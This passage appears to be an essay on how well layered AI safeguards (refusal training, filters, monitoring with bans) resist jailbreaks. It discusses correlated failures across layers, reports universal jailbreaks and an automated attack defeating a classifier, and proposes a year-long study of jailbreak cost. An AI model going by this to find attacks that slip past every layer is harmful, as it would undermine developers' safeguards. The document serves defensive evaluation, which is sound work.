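Some developers and testers are more optimistic about systems with several layers of defence, such as a model trained to refuse, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring that can lead to a ban. An attacker has to get past every layer, and getting past one may alert the company.

Three layers that each stop 90% of attacks will together let through 0.1% if their failures are independent, and 10% if they all miss the same attacks. Real systems probably fall between these, and an attacker who can adapt will look for the attacks that every layer misses. The benefit of adding layers therefore depends on how differently they work. A filter trained on the same examples as the model's refusals may add little, while a ban based on weeks of conversations could stop someone whose individual messages all look harmless.

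Some evidence supports the optimistic view. Two of the four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* withstood attack, and FAR.AI based its proposed minimum standard entirely on defences that leading developers already use. The operator of a hosted system can also repair it within a day or so of confirming an attack. Even if attackers halve the cost of a successful attack every three months, a developer that doubles it over the same period will keep it constant.

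However, AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's repairs, and its automated attack beat a classifier that had withstood long human testing. These results show that experts with good access can break strong layered systems. The optimists and pessimists disagree about how the difficulty for an ordinary criminal changes over a year, which these results don't measure.

To settle this, testers could measure the cost of finding the first universal jailbreak on the same system every three months for at least a year, using the best attackers available each time. They would test both the live product and a frozen copy from the first day, with its original filters. The frozen copy would show how fast attackers improve, and the difference between the two would show how much the developer's repairs achieve. On the live product, testers would use ordinary accounts and include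 the cost of any bans.

If attacking the frozen copy became cheaper but the cost of attacking the live product held steady, that would support the view that layered safeguards can last if the developer keeps maintaining them. If both costs fell at a similar rate, repairs would be making little difference, and an evaluation more than a few months old would deserve little trust. If neither cost fell much, annual tests might be enough. The test would need to include several developers' systems, because one company's success wouldn't show that others could match it.
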